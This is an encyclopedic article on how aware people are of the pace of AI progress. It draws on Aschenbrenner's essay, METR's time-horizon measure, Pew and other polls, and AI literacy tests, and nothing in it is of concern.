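# How widely people are aware of the pace and direction of AI progress

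## What it means to be aware of where AI is heading

Awareness of AI progress is what people and institutions know about the abilities of artificial intelligence systems, how fast those abilities are growing, and where the growth may lead. Researchers have studied it among the general public, legislators and officials, investors and executives, and people at the laboratories that build the systems. It is narrower than public opinion about AI, since a person can hold a firm opinion while knowing very little. People who work on AI often call it situational awareness, after *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT).

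### The essay and its trend lines

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says it fired him over a safety document that he had asked outside experts to comment on and that OpenAI considered sensitive, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The 165-page essay followed, as did Situational Awareness LP, a firm that invests based on his view of where AI is going.

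Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that everyone was talking about AI but hardly anyone understood what was about to happen. He estimated that "perhaps a few hundred people" did, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, and he included himself. He gave no survey or method for the figure, so it is best read as an insider's impression. He also acknowledged that these people might be wrong about the next few years.

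Aschenbrenner based his confidence on a trend argument in the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work; he used it more loosely, for models as capable as experts that could work alongside people as colleagues. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms had added about as much again by reducing the computing needed to reach the same performance. Together, these trends increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year. He added further gains from what he called unhobbling, which uses extra training and tools to turn a raw model into a chatbot, and then into an agent that can carry out long tasks.

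Four years of such growth separated OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to increase another 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, bringing an equally large jump in ability. He therefore concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the job of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

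Some steps of this argument are more solid than others. The growth in computing power is documented. The growth in algorithmic efficiency is a reasonable estimate, though a looser one since the leading laboratories stopped publishing their figures. The forecast needs somewhat more growth than those trends supply. Tenfold growth a year for four years gives a factor of 10,000, and the remaining factor of ten has to come from the upper part of his range for computing or for algorithms. The ladder from preschooler to expert is an analogy, which he himself called imperfect. He also said that progress could stall if developers ran out of internet text to train on. Still, in his account, people who kept being surprised by AI only had to look at the trends to see where it was heading.

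### Perceiving, comprehending, projecting

The phrase is decades older than the essay. It comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and in particular from work on pilots. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, gave the best-known account in a 1995 paper, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. A person first perceives the elements of a situation, then understands what they mean together, then projects how they will develop in the near future. A pilot reads the altimeter and the fuel gauge, understands that the two readings leave no margin for a diversion, and anticipates where the aircraft will be in ten minutes. Each level depends on the one below it, and a pilot can fail at any of them, for example by reading a gauge correctly without understanding what it implies.

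Endsley also devised a way to measure all this. The experimenter freezes a flight simulation without warning, blanks the displays, asks the pilot about the state of the aircraft, and compares the answers with the simulator's record. The measure does not depend on how alert the pilot thinks he or she is.

A survey could test all three levels with questions for a voter or a senator. To test perception, it could ask whether the best AI model now available could, without help, fix a software fault that would take an experienced programmer an afternoon. To test comprehension, it could ask whether the free chatbot on the respondent's phone is a fair sample of what the best models can do, and whether success at half of such repairs means that a company can do without programmers. To test projection, it could ask how long a task the best model will manage a year from now if the past trend continues,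 and how widely specialists disagree about that. Situational awareness in this sense is a grasp of what AI systems can do now, what that means, and where the trend points. An awareness gap is a difference in that knowledge between two groups, or between a group and the measured facts. Many polls ask a much easier question, which is how much the respondent has heard or read about AI. The answer is self-reported awareness, which may not match what the respondent knows.

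Other polls measure attitudes such as concern, optimism and support for regulation, which people can hold with any amount of knowledge. Two engineers may know the same figures and disagree about whether they are good news, and someone may be terrified of chatbots without ever having used one. Salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote or rank problems, is separate from both knowledge and attitudes. A poll that finds rising worry about AI does not by itself show that people have learned more about it.

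(The phrase also names an AI model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is undergoing a test, which the benchmark in *Me, Myself, and AI* measures; that is a different subject.)

### The time horizon as a yardstick

Endsley's method works because the simulator keeps a true record. The closest equivalent for AI is the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

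The procedure appears on METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed; where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

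P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the human time for the task, β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon comes off the same curve, at h × 4^(−1/β), and this has an odd consequence that METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the limits of the measure. A model that improves only on very long tasks flattens the curve, which lowers β, and its 80% horizon can then fall although it has got worse at nothing.

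METR (2026) introduced its current suite of 228 tasks in January as Time Horizon 1.1. On this suite, the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that hard.

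In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. In the January 2026 figures, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. The horizon grows a little over threefold a year at the older rate and about seventeenfold at the newer one, so someone who knows only the older figure would greatly underestimate the recent pace.

The trend in these time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. GPT-5's horizon was about 137 minutes on the earlier task suite and 214 minutes on the later one, and in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the values for recent models by up to 20%, by its own estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.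 A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people, however, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which the analysis could not check.

A subtler problem is that the same proportional increase in task length may be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with the time a task takes humans, without assuming a shape for the relation. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes but climbed steadily elsewhere. So a model can get from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the easier range, so some of the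 progress after it was easier to achieve than it looks on the chart. This does not apply to growth beyond half an hour, where the recent models are.

METR says that a 16-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and that an AI agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. The comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor on the first day, and an employee who knows the code would be quicker. The tasks are also clearly defined and a computer can grade them, which is true of few jobs. The 50% success rate averages over uneven results. On tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

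Time horizons also differ across kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. Self-driving improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the domains.

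The tests used to measure AI progress are also changing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new evidence on the abilities that matter for automating AI research. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models did less well on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

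### What a person can know today

People can know what AI can do now, how fast it is improving, or the range of informed forecasts without knowing the other two. A programmer who works with an AI agent every day may know exactly what it can do but not how quickly it got there. An investor may know the growth curve well without ever having given a model a real task.

Only answers about AI's present capability and rate of change can be checked now. A survey can test whether people know that specialists disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, but that is knowledge of what specialists believe, and it is too early to tell whether any of them is right.

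Even a careful outsider who knew every public figure could have got the pace of AI progress wrong in 2026, because outsiders can check it only as far as companies publish. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic that year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration, and it redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

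### Whether the phrase begs the question

Calling a belief "awareness" implies that it is true. Aschenbrenner's phrase "situational awareness" covered both the growth of computing power, which anyone could look up, and a forecast about 2027, which many well-informed people rejected. On that usage, a specialist who knew every number in the essay but expected progress to stall would count as unaware. The idea that only a few hundred people are aware is also flattering to those people. It can lead them to treat disagreement as ignorance, and it makes their forecasts seem more urgent, which can do harm if the forecasts are wrong.

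Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is a good recent example of informed disagreement. Drawing on evidence from inside OpenAI and Google, it argued in November 2026 that the METR chart, and the forecasts that extend it toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks), greatly exaggerate what AI does in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* supports his claim about the current level of ability. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They therefore probably succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two or three hours. On METR's clean tasks, a model that METR had listed in May succeeded half the time on tasks of 16 hours or more.

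Even so, these success rates had improved rapidly, from 23% and 13% in March. Naam's more specific claim about growth is that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success lengthened much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period from which to infer a trend, but he does base his claim on data.

Being well informed about AI does not guarantee a correct forecast. People who study its progress for a living have also misjudged it, sometimes by expecting too little. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it investigated Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

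The objection is right about the word as Aschenbrenner used it, but it is much weaker against measuring awareness, because people can check the past trend whatever they expect next. Someone who is certain that progress will stop in January can still know that the horizon went from minutes to hours between 2023 and 2025. Naam, who thinks the famous charts are badly misleading, and Mowshowitz, who thinks humanity is running out of time, would both do well on a test of that knowledge.

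Anyone testing awareness has to choose a measure of AI progress, and respondents would need different answers to pass a test based on METR's clean tasks than one based on OpenAI's daily research. Fair testers state which measure they use and count overestimates as errors. Someone who thinks a 16-hour horizon means a model can do two days of any office job understands the measure about as poorly as someone who has never heard of it.

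### How the essay's predictions have fared

Aschenbrenner's essay made enough dated claims that some can now be checked, and those about technology and infrastructure have held up well. When he wrote it, the best score he cited on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was about 60%, compared with about 80% for people with doctorates in the relevant field. He expected models to master the test within a generation or two. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that GPT-5 later scored 88.4% without tools and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, scored 94.3%. Aschenbrenner also expected electric power, more than chips, to become the constraint on growth. Dubach credits him with saying so about six months before the prominent industry figures appeared.

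Aschenbrenner's predictions about politics fared much worse than those about technology. Dubach's companion piece, *Leopold Aschenbrenner: Situational Awareness Two Years On*, counts eight predictions about technology and infrastructure as confirmed by May 2026 and eight about political economy as falsified. Dubach's explanation is that Aschenbrenner told one vivid story with specific dates instead of giving a range of probabilities. That approach works for quantities that follow regular curves, such as computing power and capital spending, but fails for elections and changes of leadership.

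Other graders have rated the technology predictions less favorably. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a June 2026 forum post whose writer acknowledged heavy help from AI, lists three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade. Aschenbrenner had also projected that a company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, but the leading laboratories were then well short of that. The totals depend on how each grader divides the essay into predictions, so they matter less than the pattern that he did best when extending a measured trend.

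Aschenbrenner's central prediction, that models will be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027, is still open. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but human researchers remained in charge and used the models largely as assistants. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's date.

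## Surveys that ask people how much they have heard about AI

Much of the evidence on public awareness of AI comes from one survey question: "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, first asked US adults this question in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has repeated it four times. Respondents can answer "a lot," "a little" or "nothing at all."

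### The American series since 2022

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round, a survey of 5,119 adults conducted from February 17 to 23, 2026. The series now spans just over three years.

| Survey | A lot | A little | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 56% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 53% | 6% |
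| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| February 2026 | 48% | 48% | 3% |

The share who had heard a lot about AI nearly doubled. The share who had heard at least a little rose from 85% to 96%, according to a companion article, *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

Almost all of the growth came before the summer of 2025. Until then, the share of people answering "a lot" had risen by about 0.7 percentage points a month. At that pace it would have risen another five or six points by February 2026, but it rose by only one. Each survey has a margin of error of 1.6 points, so the margin for the difference between two surveys is about 2.3 points, and the true change since the summer could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about three.

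In 2026 Pew also dropped the question's opening sentence, which explained that AI is designed to learn things humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. All the February respondents got the new version, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the new wording from any real change in awareness. The old introduction may have raised reported awareness by reminding people that voice assistants count as AI. It may also have lowered reported awareness by leading people who knew AI only as ChatGPT to think the question was about something more technical.

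People seemed to be interacting with AI more often, even though the share who said they had heard a lot about it barely grew. Pew also asks people how often they think they interact with AI, and the share answering "several times a day" or more rose from 31% in June 2025 to 36% in February 2026.

Over those eight months, the length of task that the best AI models could complete would have grown six- or sevenfold, at the 89-day doubling time in METR's January 2026 figures. The Pew surveys could not have shown the public keeping up with this progress, because someone who answered "a lot" in 2025 had no higher answer to give in 2026, however much more she had learned. People probably also judge "a lot" by what is normal around them. If everyone is hearing about AI every day, someone who would have said "a lot" in 2023 after reading a few articles may now say "a little."

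The sample is good by the standards of modern polling. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, interviews by telephone the few members who prefer it, and weights the answers to match the population on age, education, party, frequency of internet use and many other traits. But after refusals and dropouts at every stage, only about 3% of the people it first contacts complete a given survey. People who agree to answer questionnaires for years may follow the news more closely than their neighbors do. That would inflate measured awareness in every round, but it should distort the trend less.

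### What Americans have in mind

Much of what people have been hearing about AI is about chatbots. In August 2024, 28% of US adults told Pew that they had heard a lot about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and another 28% had heard nothing. By February 2026, 44% had heard a lot and 13% had heard nothing. The share who had heard a lot about AI in general rose by eight points over the same eighteen months, half the increase for chatbots.

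In the February survey, Pew asked for the first time what kind of AI first comes to mind. People answered in their own words, and Pew sorted the answers into categories. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% named generative AI or large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some gave an opinion instead of naming a technology, including 4% who said something negative about AI.

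Fewer than 0.5% of respondents gave AI agents, the systems whose abilities METR's time horizon measures, as their first association with AI. Agents are probably not a large part of how the public thinks about AI, or more people would have named them. But a first association is only a small part of what someone knows, and a programmer who runs agents all day might still think of ChatGPT first.

Although 44% of adults had heard a lot about chatbots, only 18% said they were extremely or very confident in their ability to use one. About half did not use chatbots at all.

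### Who says they have heard a lot

Gottfried and colleagues break both awareness questions down by group. These are the shares who said they had heard a lot in February 2026:

| Group | About AI | About chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 61% | 66% |
| Ages 30–49 | 52% | 52% |
| Ages 50–64 | 43% | 35% |
| Ages 65 and over | 36% | 20% |
| Lower income | 44% | 36% |
| Middle income | 47% | 44% |
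| Upper income | 60% | 59% |
| Men | 55% | 48% |
| Women | 41% | 38% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 45% | 39% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 53% | 49% |

Age makes the largest difference, both to how much people have heard and to the gap between AI and chatbots. Among people over 65, 36% had heard a lot about AI but only 20% had heard a lot about chatbots, and 30% had heard nothing about chatbots. So at least 16% of older Americans had heard a lot about AI but not a lot about chatbots, the product that most people now associate with it. They may have been thinking of robots, or of news about jobs or share prices. Among adults under 30, slightly more had heard a lot about chatbots than about AI.

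Upper-income adults, those with family incomes above about $155,600 for a household of three, are 13 points ahead of middle-income adults, while lower- and middle-income adults differ by only three points. The eight-point gap between the parties is modest but too large to be sampling error. The figure for Asian Americans is 68%, compared with 46% to 48% for White, Hispanic and Black adults. Pew interviewed Asian Americans only in English or Spanish, so it says its figures for them represent only English speakers.

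The difference between men and women is harder to interpret, because men may be more willing to say they know about technology. Almost equal shares of men and women used chatbots, but men were ten percentage points more likely to say they had heard a lot about them. Men were also more likely to use chatbots every day, so some of the gap in exposure is probably real.

Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) covers 37 countries, including the United States. In every country, people with more education were more likely to have heard a lot about AI. People with higher household incomes were also more likely to have heard a lot in nearly every country. In Spain, 50% of people with higher incomes had heard a lot, compared with 25% of those with lower incomes. In the Philippines, the figures were 53% and 26%.

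### How countries compare

Differences between countries are larger still. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on surveys in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. In the median country, 34% had heard a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing. The share answering "a lot" was highest in Japan (53%), France (52%) and Germany (51%), and lowest in Kenya (12%), India (14%) and Nigeria (17%). It was strongly correlated with gross domestic product per person (0.81).

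The 2026 survey found much the same pattern over a wider range. In Singapore, where output per person is close to $100,000, 53% had heard a lot about AI, and in Bangladesh, where it is about $2,600, 4% had. The share who had heard a lot rose from 2025 in 11 of the 25 countries with figures for both years, with the largest increases in Nigeria (14 points), Hungary (11) and the United Kingdom (10). It did not rise in the other 14, so the American pause was fairly typical.

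Growing awareness of AI has widened gaps within some countries. In Indonesia, the share of young adults who had heard a lot about AI rose by 19 percentage points in a year, while the share among people aged 50 and over did not change. The age gap was already very wide in South Korea in 2025, when 52% of adults under 35 had heard a lot, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

The polling company Ipsos asks people in its annual AI Monitor whether they agree with statements such as "I have a good understanding of what artificial intelligence is." The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, reproduces the international results. The share who agreed with that statement was 64% in 2022, 67% in 2023 and 2024, and 68% in 2025, when Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. The share who said they knew which products and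 services use AI also rose slowly, from 50% to 53%.

The Ipsos and Pew series are not exactly comparable, because they cover different countries and Ipsos has changed its list of countries over time. But while the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 47%, the share of people in the Ipsos countries who said they understood AI rose by only four points. Either people learned little from what they heard, or the statement was already so easy to agree with in 2022 that learning more had little effect on their answers.

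The share of people who say they understand AI seems to depend heavily on how the question is worded. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, found that about half of respondents did not feel they understood AI, or when and how it is used. Their survey, for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In the Ipsos survey, conducted in roughly the same period, about two-thirds of respondents thought they understood AI.

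Countries also rank differently when surveys ask people how well they understand AI rather than how much they have heard about it. Gillespie and colleagues found that self-reported AI literacy was higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, the opposite of what one would expect from Pew's figures on exposure. For example, 53% of Japanese and 18% of Indonesians in Pew's 2025 survey said they had heard a lot about AI. But in the Ipsos surveys, Indonesians are among the most likely to say they understand AI well, and the Japanese are among the least likely.

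The difference in samples is a more likely explanation for these results than that people in Indonesia understand AI better than people in Japan while having heard much less about it. Pew interviewed a nationally representative sample of Indonesians face to face, and 43% had heard nothing at all about AI. Ipsos and the Melbourne team interviewed people mainly online, which leaves out those without good internet access. Stanford HAI cautions that online surveys in emerging economies can overrepresent young, urban and educated people, and notes that the Nigerians in the Melbourne survey were disproportionately urban and highly educated.

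Data from Poland suggest how large the distortion can be. In 2025, 34% of all Polish adults had heard a lot about AI, including 68% of those who were online almost constantly and 26% of everyone else. A poll that reached only the constant users would have produced twice the national figure. The Melbourne researchers report that the differences between countries persisted when they controlled for age and education, which is some evidence against this explanation. But those controls leave out other differences between Indonesians who answer online surveys and those who do not, such as living in a city or being online all day.

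People in different countries also tend to answer surveys differently. Some people tend to agree with any statement a survey presents, and this tendency is stronger in some cultures than in others. Modesty can have the opposite effect, and respondents in Japan are well known among pollsters for avoiding strong claims about themselves. Both habits can still affect answers about how much someone has heard, but less than they affect agreement with a statement about having a good understanding.

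Pollsters also have to translate "a lot" and "good understanding" into dozens of languages, and a phrase that suggests mastery in one may suggest only acquaintance in another. This may partly explain why only 21% of people in South Korea, a rich and highly connected country, answered "a lot" in 2025, compared with 53% in Japan. Pew interviewed people by telephone in both countries, so the interview method cannot explain the gap.

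The interview method could, however, account for some of the strong correlation Pew found between awareness and wealth. Pew telephoned people in thirteen countries, almost all of them rich, and the median share answering "a lot" was 41%. It interviewed people face to face in ten countries, most of them poorer, and the median was 19%. Nonresponse also varies: 19% of Indians gave no answer, while almost nobody in Germany declined. It is still implausible that Kenyans have heard as much about AI as the French, but a ten-point difference between two countries is weak evidence that awareness differs. A ten-point change within one country is probably real if the method and wording stayed the same.

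### What the answer "a lot" leaves open

All these questions measure either exposure to a topic or people's own opinion of what they know. Exposure reaches at most the first level of Endsley's scale, perception, and often falls short of it, because someone can hear a lot about AI without learning how capable it currently is.

The most informative answer is "nothing at all," because people who have never heard of AI cannot know how fast it is improving. The share who give this answer therefore limits how many people can be aware of AI's pace and direction. In the United States, only 3% give it, so the limit now hardly matters. It is still important elsewhere, as in 2025 49% of Kenyans and 35% of Indians had heard nothing, and in both countries less than half of the public had heard even a little.

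People who say they have heard a lot about AI can hold opposite beliefs about what it can do. For example, two Americans, a retired teacher and a salesman, might both have told Pew in February 2026 that they had heard a lot. The teacher has read many stories about chatbots inventing court cases, and her free chatbot once failed to count the letters in a word. She thinks AI is a fancy autocomplete that could not do an hour of professional work. The salesman listens to podcasts about superintelligence and believes that AI agents already run whole companies without staff.

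The teacher's estimate is much too low, since GPT-5, by then six months old, had a time horizon of about three and a half hours. The salesman's is much too high, since OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks of a few hours in October 2026. Yet both would count as equally and highly aware on Pew's question.

In Pew's data, Americans who had heard a lot about AI still disagreed about its effects. Of this group, 20% expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be positive, 39% negative, and 32% equally positive and negative. Among those who had heard a little, the figures were 13%, 41% and 31%. The groups differed most in uncertainty, with 8% of the first and 16% of the second saying they were not sure. These answers measure attitudes rather than knowledge, but they suggest that people who have heard more about AI are more likely to have an opinion, and that how much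 they have heard is only weakly related to what that opinion is.

The scale can even put people in the wrong order. An engineer who reads METR's reports and knows roughly how long a task the best models can complete may answer "a little" because she compares herself with colleagues who build those models. She would then rank below the teacher and the salesman.

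## Tests of what people know about how AI works and what it can do

Questions with right answers could show differences in what people know about AI, but pollsters seldom ask them. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Pew asks the public only about broad attitudes. She said even a phrase such as "AI recognizes patterns in data" might confuse someone like her retired aunt, who would wonder what data and patterns were. Researchers who study professionals also tend not to test them. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on clinicians and AI, found 76 studies that assessed participants' knowledge of AI, of which 66 asked people to rate themselves and only 10 tested them.

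### How people think a chatbot answers

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults several factual questions, including what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. They published the full dataset, which Mishra (2026) reanalyzed in *How do people think AI works?*

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
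| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

No more than about 28% of respondents really knew the answer, and probably fewer, since some of the correct answers were probably guesses. Random guessing among the four answers would give 25% correct, and the survey's margin of error is 3.2 points. The standard correction for guessing would put the share who knew at only 4%, but that assumes everyone else guessed evenly, when 45% chose the database and only 6% the human. The four answers add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say they were unsure, and some may have picked the database because it sounded most like a computer. Others may have picked it because they had seen a chatbot search the web, which would make their answer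 less wrong than it seems.

People did much better when asked what chatbots are for. About 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, while 5% thought they mainly play video games. When asked how AI learns to write, 39% correctly said that it reads huge amounts of text, 33% said that programmers wrote down rules, and 23% said that people typed in answers to millions of questions.

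People seem to learn almost nothing about how chatbots work by using them. Among regular users, 27% chose the correct answer about what happens after a prompt and 44% chose the database answer, nearly the same as in the whole sample. Similarly, 49% of users and 52% of non-users knew that an AI "hallucinates" when it makes things up. Education made more difference. College graduates did better than people without degrees on how AI learns and on hallucination, although Mishra does not give the percentages.

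### Knowing the word and knowing the thing

On April 7, 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for, after telling them that tools like ChatGPT are built on LLMs. 34% correctly answered "large language model," and 48% were not sure. The share who answered correctly was 60% in Generation Z, 44% among millennials and 18% among baby boomers. Among daily users of AI, 41% answered correctly. That group had only about 180 people and a margin of error of about seven points, so its lead over everyone else is barely larger than chance would produce.

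Vocabulary is a poor guide to what people know about AI's abilities. Someone could have learned an AI abbreviation in 2023 and paid no attention to AI since, while a shop owner who has an AI agent do her bookkeeping may never have needed to learn it.

Many US adults evidently know that AI can give wrong answers that sound right, but don't know that this is called "hallucinating." *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 US adults, conducted online in October 2025. In it, 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 53% said they had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real. About 47% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate," and 40% said they knew what the expression meant.

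The survey included five statements about errors that are clearly true or false.

| Statement | Right | Wrong | Neither agreed nor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Even when an AI gives a definitive answer, it might still be wrong" (true) | 74% | 5% | 20% |
| "If AI is connected to the internet, it will never make things up" (false) | 68% | 9% | 24% |
| "AI may give you a wrong answer when you ask it a fact" (true) | 66% | 9% | 25% |
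| "With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth" (false) | 51% | 18% | 31% |
| "AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way" (false) | 49% | 15% | 36% |

These results are more encouraging than the Searchlight ones, and few people were firmly wrong about any of the statements. But all five statements concern AI's failures, so they can identify people who trust AI too much but not people who underestimate it. Someone who believed that AI is useless and gets everything wrong would have a perfect score.

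### Self-ratings and test scores

In April 2025, 12% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2025) that they knew a great deal about AI, and another 35% said they knew a good amount. Four months later, 28% of the Searchlight sample picked the correct description of how a chatbot produces an answer. The two surveys sampled different people, so they can't show whether those who felt confident were the ones who got the question wrong. Researchers would have to give the same people a self-rating and a test to find that out.

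Markus and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, developed a 51-question test covering how AI works, how to apply and detect it, its ethics, and generative AI. They gave it to 514 German-speaking adults, who also rated their own AI skills in a questionnaire. The correlation between test scores and self-ratings was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The test's reliability was 0.83, and if the questionnaire's was the same, correcting for measurement error in both would raise the correlation only to about 0.05. The test did measure something, since its scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on another knowledge test.

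*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled this result with two other correlations, 0.21 among 120 people and 0.05 among 2,131 people who took a shortened test. The pooled correlation was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. All three studies come from one research program and use versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, and the largest reports a significance level that does not fit its sample size. The evidence is too narrow to establish the general correlation, but nothing in it suggests that a self-rating can replace a test.

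One possible explanation is that the two instruments cover different things, such as confidence in using AI and textbook knowledge of it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, reduced that problem by building both measures on the same framework. They surveyed teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan in February 2025, and 288 completed both measures. A typical self-rating item was "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." A typical test item was to choose which of four classroom jobs involving a video game called for a high "temperature," the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The answer was brainstorming new costumes for the characters. Correlations between parts of the self-rating and parts of the test were weak, ranging from 0.07 to 0.24, and the two parts that dealt with concepts correlated at 0.24.

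Some teachers overestimated their knowledge and others underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues sorted the teachers into six groups by their pattern of answers. One group of 43 rated themselves high and scored low, while another of 59 rated themselves low and scored about average. When the researchers analyzed teachers with and without earlier AI training separately, they found overestimation only among those with some training. A little training may raise confidence faster than knowledge, but confident people may also be more likely to sign up for training.

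By contrast, *Quantifying the AI readiness gap* found that comfort with AI correlated strongly with test scores among 528 people who work in radiation treatment for cancer. Expertise probably varies more in a field that employs both physicists and nurses than it does among schoolteachers, and people can judge their own level more easily when the differences are large. About 30% of those who started the survey dropped out, perhaps because they found it too hard, so the remaining sample may not be typical. Self-ratings may therefore indicate knowledge within some professions, but it would be risky to assume that they do so for the public.

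These findings do not apply directly to the Pew series, which measures how much people have heard rather than how skilled they are. They are a bigger problem for the Ipsos statement about having a good understanding of AI, which is a self-rating of this kind.

### Questions about what AI can do

Even the good knowledge tests would reveal little about awareness of progress. *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* used an established test of 31 questions and gives "What makes AI intelligent?" as a sample. The options are that it can walk and talk, that it has an artificial brain, that it is at least as intelligent as humans, and that it acts rationally to achieve a goal as well as possible. The last is a textbook definition and would also have been the right answer thirty years ago. Test designers like such questions because they do not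 go out of date, but for the same reason the answers cannot show whether someone has noticed any change in AI.

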